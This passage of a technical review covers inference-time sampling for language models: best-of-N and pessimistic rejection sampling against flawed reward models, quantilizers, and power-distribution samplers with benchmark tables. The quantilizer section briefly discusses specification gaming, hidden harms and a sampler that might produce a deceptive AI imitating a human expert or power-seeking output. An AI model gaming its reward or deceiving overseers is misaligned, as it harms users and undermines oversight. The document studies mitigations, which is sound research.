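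The program then uses rejection sampling, drawing texts from the base model and accepting each text x with probability max(0, r(x) − λ)/(R − λ). In the toy case, it always accepts D, accepts C half the time, and needs eight draws on average. If it accepts none of N draws, it returns one more draw from the base model. In general, it needs around R/β draws, compared with exp(R/β) for the tilted distribution. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is on the order of ten draws instead of 22,000.

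If D is worthless, the chi-squared target at β = 0.25 has a true quality of 1.2, slightly above the best that best-of-N can achieve. More draws give a better estimate of λ and a better chance that some text passes, but they don't change the target, so D's probability stays near 0.4, whereas under best-of-N it approaches 1 as the number of draws grows.

Once N is large enough for the chosen β, the shortfall is at most about

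√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Choosing β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √(C · ε²), which matches the best possible rate. In the example with C = 10 and ε = 0.01, each term is about 0.03. But the ideal β depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. The guarantee is also only a lower bound, so if accuracy starts well above it, more draws may still lower accuracy towards it.

### Results on GSM8K

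Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per problem and repeatedly drew subsets from them. They compared best-of-N at N = 8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at the same limit, using four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from the base model, with the smallest reward model at the top.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
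|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

Pessimism turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model but hurt performance with the strongest, especially for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues examined one problem in detail and found that no wrong answer scored as high under ARMO-RM as the best correct answer. Drawing more answers is safe then, and pessimism only limits the improvement. The comparison also slightly favours pessimism, because they chose the best β but left N at its maximum. With a well-tuned N, best-of-N was about as accurate. In practice, pessimism mainly helps people who can't tune N, and a better reward model mattered far more than the choice between the two algorithms.

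Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, including unusually good ones. They instead lower the scores of individual answers, using a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction error is large, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the answer's reward.

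On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%, slightly below the 82.6% peak reached with the penalty. Random features worked much worse than the reward model's features. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy at N = 512 was 22.1% with the penalty alone, which favors familiar answers, but 11.0% when the reward was added. Adding the reward also lowered accuracy on MATH500. Part of the penalty's preference was for answers in the requested format, which the wordy wrong solution did not follow.

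### Quantilizers

The methods so far need some information about where the reward is wrong, or how wrong it is on average. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which needs neither. It ranks actions by the proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, that distribution might describe how likely a person is to take each action. For a language model, an action is a whole text. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser.

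Suppose that each text x has a hidden cost c(x), such as harm that the proxy reward misses, and that no cost is negative. Restricting the base distribution to its top fraction q and renormalising multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q. The quantilizer's distribution Q therefore satisfies Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q, and

Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(x) · c(x).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most ten times the base distribution's, whatever the hidden costs are. If the base model writes something disastrous once in a million texts, this quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000.

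The same argument covers best-of-N, which never raises a text's probability by more than a factor of N, so its expected harm is at most N times the base model's. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same guarantee and gets more proxy reward than best-of-N. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same cap on probabilities gets more. In the toy case with a worthless D, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 has a true quality of 1.5, compared with 1.19 for best-of-5. At q = 0.05, however, the quantilizer always returns D.

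### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative. Suppose half of the base model's texts do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The average hidden cost is zero, so the formula would give a bound of zero. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might sample only from the harmful half.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when there is a limit on how much the proxy can underestimate an action. If the limit is instead on how much the proxy can overestimate an action, either pure optimisation or pure imitation gives a better guarantee. With no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

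He also tested quantilizers in three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards, training each one to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. The quantilizers earned more true reward than reinforcement learning agents in all three games, but they clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations in only one game, and only at q = 0.01. Quantilizing did not work best in the game that met the conditions of the guarantee.

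The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe, because limiting harm to ten times the base model's level offers little protection if the base model often causes harm. Prompts make the base distribution harder to trust. Carey points out in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a language model continuing a prompt resembles a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write that prompt. For an unusual prompt, q is tiny, so the guarantee relative to ordinary human writing is very weak.

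MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave badly in repeated games. The increases in probability from each choice multiply, so ten separate choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely. Methods that steer one token at a time have the same problem, so a useful guarantee needs to cap how much the probability of the whole text can increase, as best-of-N does.

### Does more power always bring more danger?

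*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing offers little advantage over the underlying model. A single draw from a model of good human behaviour is unlikely to seize power, but it is also unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Lowering q can make both outcomes more likely. A quantilizer meant to sample an exceptionally able biologist might instead sample a deceptive AI imitating one.

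The post also argues that training a larger model for longer is probably a better use of computation than selecting from many draws. Choosing from the top fraction q takes about 1/q draws but provides only log₂(1/q) bits of selection.

In a reply, one commenter disputes the comparison because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that maximise a reward without a trusted base distribution, not safer than the base model itself. They are useful when the base distribution is safe and modest filtering is enough. The commenter considers the risk that the training data were never safe more important than the tradeoff between filtering and safety, and suggests that training a second model on the filtered outputs could avoid repeated filtering.

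Another reader suggests feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that the standard of its ordinary good work gradually rises. The post's author thinks this might be better than asking directly for superhuman work, but still sees a possible continuous path from average human ability to a dangerous system.

According to a third comment, the guarantee requires a bound on hidden costs. The proof strictly needs only the average hidden cost under the base model to be small. But nobody can estimate that average by sampling if most of it comes from a disaster too rare to appear in the sample.

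The objection is right that quantilizing cannot make a base model safer, but danger need not grow as fast as usefulness. Quantilizing multiplies the probability of harmful text by at most 1/q, and the actual increase depends on whether harmful texts score highly on the proxy. If they are no more common among the top-scoring texts than elsewhere, selection improves the output without adding danger. The case for quantilizing is strongest when the desired output is only moderately rare and disasters are far rarer.

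### Sampling and fine-tuning at the same distance

Best-of-N can make a text at most N times as likely as it is under the base model, which is an advantage over RL fine-tuning that KL divergence doesn't measure. Suppose the base model has a 1 in 10²⁸ chance of writing a certain harmful text. A fine-tuned model could write it 1% of the time, keep the relative probabilities of all other texts the same, and still be only 0.59 nats from the base model. Best-of-4 can be up to 0.64 nats away, but its chance of returning that text is at most 4 in 10²⁸. The exact tilted distribution also limits how much any probability can rise, but training only approximates that distribution. An average KL measurement can miss a large error on one rare text.

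Best-of-N shows no such advantage in experiments on average quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* finds that RL uses more KL than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. At the same KL, best-of-N is therefore further along the curve, which helps before the peak and hurts after it. This fits the earlier result, cited in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, that best-of-N often has a higher win rate than KL-penalised RL at the same KL. A given proxy score corresponded to a similar gold score under both methods.

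In practice, the amount of sampling required also limits over-optimisation. Best-of-N needs exponentially more draws to move further from the base model, whereas a fine-tuned model needs only one draw per prompt at any distance. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a KL penalty during training raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score, so it was not a good substitute for that limit.

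## How can a model be sampled in favour of what it already finds likely?

Most of the methods so far need a reward from outside the base model, and a flawed reward can steer a search towards bad text. A program can instead use the base model's own log-probability as the reward. This requires no checker, reward model or training data, but it only helps if correct answers tend to be more likely under the model than wrong ones. Texts that are likely as a whole are also hard to find, because a likely next token can lead to an unlikely text.

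### The power distribution

Karan and Du aim at the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each complete continuation to a power α and renormalises:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α,

where the sum runs over all continuations y. At α = 1 this is the base model's own distribution, and as α grows, the most likely text takes nearly all the probability. If one text is twice as likely as another under the base model, α = 4 makes it 16 times as likely.

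The power distribution is the tilted distribution for the reward r(x) = β(α − 1) · log p(x). Then exp(r(x)/β) equals p(x)^(α−1), and multiplying by p(x) gives p(x)^α. If the reward is log p(x), then α = 1 + 1/β, so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. The earlier result about tilted distributions applies here, so no distribution at the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher average log-probability.

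In the toy case, setting α = 4 raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.88 and lowers the probability of D to less than 1 in 10,000. The average reward falls from 0.75 to 0.13 because A, the most likely answer in this example, is also the worst.

### Why a low temperature gives something else

Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, so it is easy to assume that a temperature of 1/α produces the power distribution. Karan and Du prove that it does not. Let s be the text so far, v a possible next token and y a possible ending. The power distribution chooses v with a probability proportional to

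Σ p(svy)^α,

while low-temperature sampling uses

p(sv)^α = ( Σ p(svy) )^α,

with both sums running over the endings y. One is a sum of powers and the other a power of a sum. For α above 1, the power of the sum is larger whenever v has more than one possible ending, and the gap widens as the probability spreads over more endings. Low-temperature sampling therefore gives too much weight to tokens that lead to many individually unlikely texts.

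Suppose a model writes two tokens, each a or b, with p(aa) = 0, p(ab) = 0.44, p(ba) = 0.28 and p(bb) = 0.28. With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each full text, so a as the first token has weight 0.44² = 0.194 and b has weight 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157. The text then starts with a about 55% of the time. Low-temperature sampling instead squares the total probability of each first token. The weight of a is the same, but the weight of b is 0.56² = 0.314, so the text starts with b about 62% of the time. This lowers the probability of ab, the most likely text, from 0.44 to 0.38.

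*Scalable Power Sampling* gives the example of a model answering "What is 2 + 2?" The model starts with a plan 40% of the time and a guess 60%. Plans lead to the right answer in 95% of cases and guesses in 55%, so the base model is right 71% of the time. At α = 4, low-temperature sampling chooses the plan 16.5% of the time and is right 74% of the time. The power distribution chooses the plan 55% of the time and is right 86% of the time.

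That advantage depends on the plan having only one wording, because a good plan with many wordings can get less total weight than a worse plan with few. If the model could write the plan in four equally likely ways, each version would have a quarter of the probability, and the plan's total weight at α = 4 would fall by a factor of 64. Sampling from the power distribution would then produce the plan about 2% of the time and be right 70% of the time, slightly less often than the base model.

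### Karan and Du's algorithm

Normalising the power distribution requires a sum over all texts, which nobody can compute. Karan and Du avoid this sum by using Metropolis–Hastings, which needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities. Revising full-length drafts from the outset could take an enormous number of steps, so their program grows the text in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a maximum of 3,072. For each block, it targets the power distribution over texts that stop at the end of that block.

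1. The program extends the text by 192 tokens, drawing each one from the base model at a temperature of 1/α. With α = 4, that is 0.25.
2. It picks a cut at random, with every position in the text so far equally likely.
3. It keeps everything before the cut and regenerates the rest of the text at the same temperature, up to the end of the current block.
4. It accepts or rejects the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with p(x)^α as the target.
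5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 ten times, then moves to the next block.

The cut can fall in any earlier block, so the program can still change the opening of an answer late in the process.

Drawing the drafts at temperature 1/α simplifies the acceptance ratio. For each position, let z be the sum of p(v)^α over all possible next tokens v. The chance of drawing a particular token v at this temperature is p(v)^α / z. The powers in the proposal cancel those in the target, and the ratio becomes

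(product of z along the new ending) / (product of z along the old ending).

The value of z is close to 1 when one next token is nearly certain and small when several are plausible. At α = 4, next-token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a z of 0.14. If the new ending has one more such choice than the old one but is otherwise equal, the program accepts it 14% of the time. The revisions therefore favour endings in which the model is confident at every step.

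In Karan and Du's tests, accuracy on MATH500 peaked at α = 4 but changed little above α = 2. Without revisions, the algorithm reduces to low-temperature sampling. Two revisions per block raised accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, ten added at most another 3 to 4, and further revisions made little difference.

### The cost of revising

When the program is working on block k, the text has kB tokens, where B is the block size. A random cut leaves kB/2 of them to regenerate on average. With N revisions per block, a text of T tokens requires about

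Σ N · kB/2 ≈ N · T² / (4B)

tokens, where k runs from 1 to T/B. Ordinary generation takes T tokens, so the program generates N · T/(4B) times as many. Karan and Du's answers to MATH500 problems averaged 679 tokens. With N = 10 and B = 192, the factor is 6,790/768, or 8.84.

This estimate is somewhat low because it leaves out the first draft of each block and approximates the sum. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) derives a fuller formula, 1 + N(T/B + 1)/4, which gives about 12 for the same setting. The factor grows with the length of the answer, reaching 43.5 at the maximum of 3,072 tokens.

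The revisions also add waiting time because each one starts from the result of the previous one, so a graphics processor (GPU) that could generate dozens of texts at once generates only one. Across four models and four tests, Azizi and colleagues measured waits 10 to 43 times as long as those for ordinary generation. Even if every cut fell within the latest block, ten revisions would multiply the number of tokens generated by about six.

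*PreSTO* (2026) speeds up sampling while keeping the same algorithm. It uses predictive prefetching, which prepares likely branches of the chain in advance. Most other faster samplers change how a program finds likely texts.

### Looking ahead with rollouts

*Scalable Power Sampling* corrects the low-temperature distribution one step at a time. The power distribution's probability for a next token v is proportional to

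p(v | s)^α · F(v), where F(v) = Σ p(y | sv)^α.

The factor F(v) measures how concentrated the model's probability is over the endings that follow v. At the last token no endings remain, so F(v) is 1 for every token and low-temperature sampling is exact. At earlier tokens, F(v) equals the average of p(y | sv)^(α−1) over endings drawn from the base model, so a program can estimate it from rollouts.

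In the experiments, the program considers the eight most likely candidates and draws eight rollouts for each. To save time, it works on blocks of tokens and can cut the rollouts short. The estimate of each F(v) is correct on average, but the probabilities computed from these estimates are biased because they involve a ratio. A correction called the jackknife recomputes the probabilities with each rollout left out in turn and uses the changes to cancel most of the bias. With M rollouts, the remaining bias shrinks like 1/M² instead of 1/M. Removing the correction lowered accuracy by 4.3% on average.

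Eight rollouts are few for this estimate, because the single most likely one can determine almost all of it. At α = 4, the program averages the cubes of the endings' probabilities, so an ending that is 5 nats more likely than another contributes e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times as much.

The method was nevertheless at least as accurate as Karan and Du's in all nine comparisons on three base models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved 75.8% of MATH500, compared with 74.8%, and took an average of 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5. The largest gain in accuracy was on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-7B, from 62.2% to 75.6%. The smallest time saving was on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, from an average of 0.63 minutes to 0.25.

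### Growing a weighted population

Power-SMC applies sequential Monte Carlo to the power distribution, growing 64 texts in parallel. It draws each text's next token v from a proposal distribution q, then multiplies that text's weight by p(v)^α / q(v).

The best q is again the model's distribution at temperature 1/α. The multiplier averages Σ p(v)^α for every q, but when q(v) is proportional to p(v)^α, it equals that sum whichever token is drawn. Azizi and colleagues prove that among proposals that depend only on the text so far, only this one removes that source of randomness. The multiplier is then the same z that determines acceptance in Karan and Du's algorithm, and the 64 texts are compared by the model's confidence along each of them.

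This competition can end too early, because a text that opens with a few predictable words gains weight before it reaches any reasoning, and its copies soon fill the population. Azizi and colleagues therefore raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, adjusting the weights so that the final target stays the same. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 76.2% with the gradual increase, 74.0% without it, and 72.6% when the program never copied texts and only picked one at the end according to its weight.

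With Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC was 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's algorithm, depending on the test. Across all four models, it was about 5 to 40 times faster. On MATH500, Power-SMC solved 71.5% of the problems and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, while Karan and Du's algorithm solved 70.6% and took 28 times as long.

Power-SMC is fast because it generates texts in parallel, even though it generates more tokens in total. It generates 64 tokens for every token of the answer, compared with about 12 for Karan and Du's algorithm at its original settings on MATH500. On an idle GPU, the answer arrives much sooner, but Power-SMC could be more expensive for a service that already fills its GPUs with other requests. Memory is less of a concern because Power-SMC needed 18.4 gigabytes with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 15.5 for a single text.

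*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reduces the large model's work by having a smaller model write the drafts. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model drafting for an 8-billion-parameter one, sampling from the power distribution gave 10% higher single-answer accuracy than ordinary sampling from the large model.

### Cutting where the model is uncertain

Most tokens in a solution are almost determined by the tokens before them. If the choice of method comes at token 10 of a 600-token proof, a uniformly random cut falls at or before that token only once in 60 tries on average. Revisions from later cuts mostly reword the same argument.

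The entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p(v) · log p(v), shows where several tokens are plausible. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The program already has the next-token probabilities, so computing the entropy takes almost no extra compute.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to reduce computation. Its method skips revising a block if no token's entropy exceeds a threshold. In the remaining blocks, it cuts the text shortly before uncertain tokens, generates five alternative endings in parallel, and chooses among them by their acceptance ratios. One version confines the cuts to the current block, which limits how much text each revision regenerates. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this version was 3.5 to 8.5 times faster than Karan and Du's algorithm on MATH500 and 9.3 to 12.6 times faster on HumanEval, depending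 on the threshold. Guo and colleagues ran both samplers in the same software, so the speedup comes from the algorithm.

Accuracy was similar or slightly better. Allowing cuts anywhere in the text gave 75.8% on MATH500, and confining them to the current block gave 75.4%, compared with Karan and Du's reported 74.8%. These figures use the best of four thresholds for each test. In eight repeated runs, the gain on MATH500 was statistically significant at thresholds up to 0.4, while HumanEval and GPQA showed no clear difference.

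In *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) instead look for sudden increases in entropy. Entropy often stays high for several tokens after an important choice, while the model works out the consequences, but the increase marks where the choice began. Their program picks a cut point with probability proportional to the fourth power of the increase in entropy from the previous token.

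They tested whether increases in entropy mark decisions by regenerating solutions 16 times from each of several positions. The number of distinct final answers, as a share of the 16 attempts, averaged 0.63 after the largest increases and 0.47 after the smallest. An increase in entropy is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of a decision.

A non-uniform choice of cut point requires a correction, because the new text has different entropies from the old one, so the chance of choosing the same cut point in the reverse move is also different. Zhou and colleagues include the ratio of these two chances in the acceptance probability, which leaves the target distribution unchanged. Guo and colleagues omit the ratio, which makes the rule simpler but introduces a small error.

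Zhou and colleagues also prove that their cuts can greatly reduce the number of revisions needed. They model the possible solutions as a tree with k decisions on every path and nearly equal probability for every complete path. In this model, the number of revisions grows in proportion to k. With uniform cuts, it grows at least in proportion to the length of the text divided by the position of the first decision. For a 600-token text with five decisions, the first at token 10, k is 5 and the ratio is 60. Real solutions are much less symmetrical, so the theorem explains why the method might help but doesn't predict by how much.

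### Running chains at several powers

A high α makes it hard for a revision to leave a likely but wrong answer, because the program rejects most less likely alternatives. A low α lets the chain move freely but leaves it with worse texts. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, run several chains at once with different values of α, a technique from statistical physics called parallel tempering. Neighbouring chains occasionally offer to exchange their texts. If the chain with power α₁ holds text x and the one with the higher power α₂ holds text y, they swap with probability

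min( 1, [ p(x) / p(y) ]^(α₂ − α₁) ).

A swap always goes ahead if it gives the sharper chain a more likely text. If the powers differ by 1, a swap that gives it a text one tenth as likely goes ahead 10% of the time. The program has already computed both probabilities, so a swap doesn't require running the model again.

This method improves the search more than it speeds it up. With Qwen3-8B, four chains solved 88.0% of MATH500, compared with 82.2% for Karan and Du's algorithm and 84.1% for Power-SMC. A single chain with enough extra revisions to generate as many tokens as the four chains solved 85.6%, and chains that never swapped solved 86.0%. On the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the method beat the longer single chain by 3 points, or about two problems.

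Because the GPU processes the chains together, running four took only 1.03 times as long as running one on a coding test with Qwen3-8B. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, running three took 1.72 times as long as running one. The memory for stored intermediate results rose by a factor of 3.7 in the first case and 2.5 in the second.

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also found that earlier programs regenerate a text only up to its current length, so a revision can shorten an answer but never lengthen it again. If a program instead reserves a fixed number of positions, including empty ones after the end of the answer, a later revision can continue past the old ending.

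### Choosing α for each question

All the samplers above normally return an answer at a fixed α, but the best value varies between questions. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, tried α = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 MATH500 problems. One problem needed α = 16 for its best accuracy, while α = 2 was enough to solve another every time. Compared with using the best value for each problem, using α = 4 throughout lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, and using α = 2 lowered it by 13.

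Let P be the chance that the power distribution gives a correct answer. When α rises slightly, the probability of each text changes in proportion to how far its log-probability is above or below the average. Adding up these changes over the correct texts gives

dP/dα = P · (1 − P) · δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of correct texts minus that of wrong ones, with both averages taken under the current power distribution. Raising α helps when δ is positive and hurts when it is negative. In the 2 + 2 example, δ at α = 1 is 0.46 if the plan has one wording and −0.19 if it has four.

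A program that answers a new question has no correct answer to compare its texts with, so Xiao and colleagues use agreement between answers instead. Their program draws several answers. It raises α if the answers that agree with the others have higher log-probabilities, and lowers α if they have lower ones. It then takes a majority vote among the answers drawn at the final α.

The adaptive method solved 81.4% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for Karan and Du's algorithm at α = 4. The comparison is uneven because only the adaptive method votes over many answers. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, a majority vote over 16 ordinary samples from the same model solved 78.9%, so voting alone could account for much of the improvement. Each vote also requires a separate run of the slow Metropolis–Hastings sampler.

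### Comparing the samplers

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare. Ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B solved 32.9% of HumanEval in Karan and Du's experiments and 64.0% in Azizi and colleagues' experiments. That gap is far larger than most differences between samplers, and it probably reflects differences in prompts and in how the programs extract answers.

Zhou and colleagues ran several samplers in the same setup and averaged the results over eight runs, or 64 for the AIME. The table shows each sampler's accuracy, in per cent, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

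| Sampler | MATH500 | AIME 2026 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.1 | 4.8 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Low temperature | 68.3 | 6.4 | 55.8 | 33.1 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, uniform cuts | 73.1 | 9.5 | 59.8 | 32.4 |
| Rollout-corrected tokens | 78.2 | 10.6 | 51.2 | 32.5 |
| Weighted population | 78.9 | 11.8 | 55.2 | 32.0 |
| Metropolis–Hastings, cuts at entropy increases | 79.0 | 13.1 | 59.9 | 34.1 |

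Low temperature alone provides most of the improvement over ordinary sampling on MATH500 and HumanEval, with almost no extra computation. On GPQA, it beats every other sampler except the one that cuts at entropy increases. That sampler was best or tied for best in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test, but its lead was often less than a point. Zhou and colleagues had to write their own versions of the rollout and population methods, which may not perform as well as the originals.

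None of these figures measures how closely a sampler follows the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues argue that existing samplers work mainly as searches for likely text.

The speed measurements use different baselines too, but they give a rough idea of the choices.

| Sampler | Time measured |
|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings, uniform cuts | 10 to 43 times ordinary generation |
| Rollout-corrected tokens | Up to about 11 times faster than uniform cuts |
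| Weighted population | About 5 to 40 times faster than uniform cuts |
| Entropy-guided, cuts within the current block | 3.5 to 12.6 times faster than uniform cuts |
| Parallel tempering | 1.03 to 1.72 times as long as a single chain |

The weighted population best suits a single user who wants a quick answer, since it adds little waiting time and its accuracy on mathematics is close to the best. Someone who pays by the token could instead use a simpler method, which is to draw several answers independently and keep the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Zhou and colleagues compared their own sampler with this form of best-of-N, giving best-of-N at least as many tokens. Their sampler was more accurate in all six comparisons when the independent answers came from ordinary sampling. When the answers came from low-temperature sampling, it was more accurate in five of the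 six and less accurate on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

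## Is high likelihood a sound substitute for a reward?

The evidence that correct answers are likelier than wrong ones under the base model is strong in some comparisons and weak in others.

### The case for likelihood

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, treat the base model's log-probability as a self-reward. They argue that a model can improve by grading its own work, even though this adds no new information, because grading is easier than writing. The probability of a given text is quick to compute, but finding the most likely text is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method always works. A model's best answers may therefore already be likely but hard to find.

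One study tested whether high likelihood can stand in for a reward, using seven models and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. For each question, the researchers sampled up to 50 answers from a model and kept the one with the highest total log-probability. This beat a single ordinary sample for every combination of model and test. The gains over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, were less consistent, but every model improved on at least one test, and every test had at least one model that improved.

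They also compared the log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers. A larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones lay above any threshold they chose. Karan and Du found a similar pattern on MATH500, where their sampler's answers were more likely per token than ordinary samples and more often correct. They add that maximising likelihood directly may not be the best way to reason, which is why they chose an intermediate α.

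In Huang and colleagues' experiments, drawing more than 10 or 20 answers usually made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. They attribute the drop with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to a weak model whose likelihood was a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school word problems, selecting by likelihood favoured short answers that left out the reasoning.

### Choosing between answers to one question

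Pooling answers to many questions can make likelihood look more useful than it is. Suppose a model's answers to an easy question are all correct and have log-probabilities near −20, while its answers to a hard question are all wrong and have log-probabilities near −80. Likelihood then predicts correctness perfectly across the two questions, but it doesn't help a sampler, which has to choose between answers to the same question.

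Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured these relationships separately, using eight decoding methods and six tests. Across MATH500 questions, likelihood and correctness were almost perfectly correlated for Qwen3-8B-Base. This correlation somewhat overstates how well likelihood predicts whether an individual answer is correct, because they averaged the answers within ten groups before computing it. The relationship was weaker on science, medicine and coding questions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, it was negative for base models.

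Among answers to the same question, the correlations were often weak and could be positive or negative. They were larger for questions the model answered correctly more often. Changing a decoding method's settings almost always produced more likely text, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose.

High likelihood can be a very poor substitute for a reward. In the toy case, sharpening to α = 4 put 0.88 of the probability on the worst answer. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give a rule that covers graded rewards as well as right-or-wrong ones. As α increases, the average reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under the current power distribution, between the reward and the log-probability. In the toy case this covariance is −0.52 at α = 1, so sharpening lowers the average reward from the start.

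In a control experiment on a model with random weights, power sampling raised the average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, as intended, but accuracy on MATH500 stayed at zero. The model's likelihoods contained no information about mathematics.

Strong sharpening may not help even when mild sharpening does. Suppose that three differently worded solutions lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.10, and that one wrong solution has probability 0.14. The remaining 0.56 is split evenly among 100 texts, each with a different wrong answer. A single draw is correct 30% of the time at α = 1, 57% at α = 2, 44% at α = 4 and about 1% at α = 16. Sharpening first removes the scattered mistakes, then concentrates probability on the most likely text, which is wrong. Xiao and colleagues prove that at very high α, whether more sharpening helps depends only on whether the most likely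 correct text is more probable than the most likely wrong one.

### What the samplers actually do

Talwar and colleagues question whether existing programs sample from the power distribution. They ran Metropolis–Hastings for 400 revision steps and compared its acceptance rule with a simpler one based only on each text's probability under the target. The full rule also corrects for how likely the program is to propose each text. As α rose, this correction mattered less. The sampler was reduced to hill-climbing, accepting almost nothing except likelier text, and the chains stopped exploring.

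The arithmetic makes this plausible. If the base model writes the drafts at its normal temperature, and the drafts are of equal length and cut at the same place, the rule accepts a draft that is d nats less likely than the current one with probability exp(−(α − 1)d). At α = 4, that is 5% for a draft 1 nat less likely and about 1 in 10 trillion for one 10 nats less likely. Talwar and colleagues note that blocks of text typically differ by tens of nats. Karan and Du generate drafts at a low temperature, which changes the acceptance ratio, so their chain moves towards confident endings instead. A chain might also rarely move because it has reached a very concentrated target, so a lack of movement alone doesn't prove that the sampler has failed.

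The evidence against Power-SMC, the weighted-population method, is more direct. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 particles at α = 4 and checked the weights every 64 tokens. Between checks, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8. By the end, the particles shared only six distinct prefixes. On one MATH500 question, the final texts had nearly the same log-likelihoods at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, although a faithful sampler should produce more likely texts at a higher α.

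If the sampler is just searching for likely text, a simpler search should work as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 texts in parallel at low temperature. Every 64 tokens, they kept the four with the highest total log-probability and copied them to return to 16. They also tried ordinary best-of-N on complete low-temperature texts, choosing by either total or average log-probability. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Power-RLOO, in the last row, is a fine-tuning method.

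| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Periodic selection | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
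| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Power-RLOO | Collapsed | Collapsed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, periodic selection came within one point of Power-SMC for all three models. With Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered 6.9 of the 7.5 points that Power-SMC gained over low temperature. This supports the view that selection explains most of the improvement in mathematics. But on GPQA, periodic selection was worse than both Power-SMC and low temperature every time, so it isn't a general replacement for Power-SMC.

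### Testing the target itself

The power distribution might be a good target even if a sampler approximates it poorly. To test this, Talwar and colleagues used a method called Power-RLOO to fine-tune models to match the distribution. Power-RLOO changes the weights, so it tests the target but isn't a way to steer a fixed model.

Let p be the base model and q the model in training. Each token x in an answer has a cost of

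log q(x) − α · log p(x),

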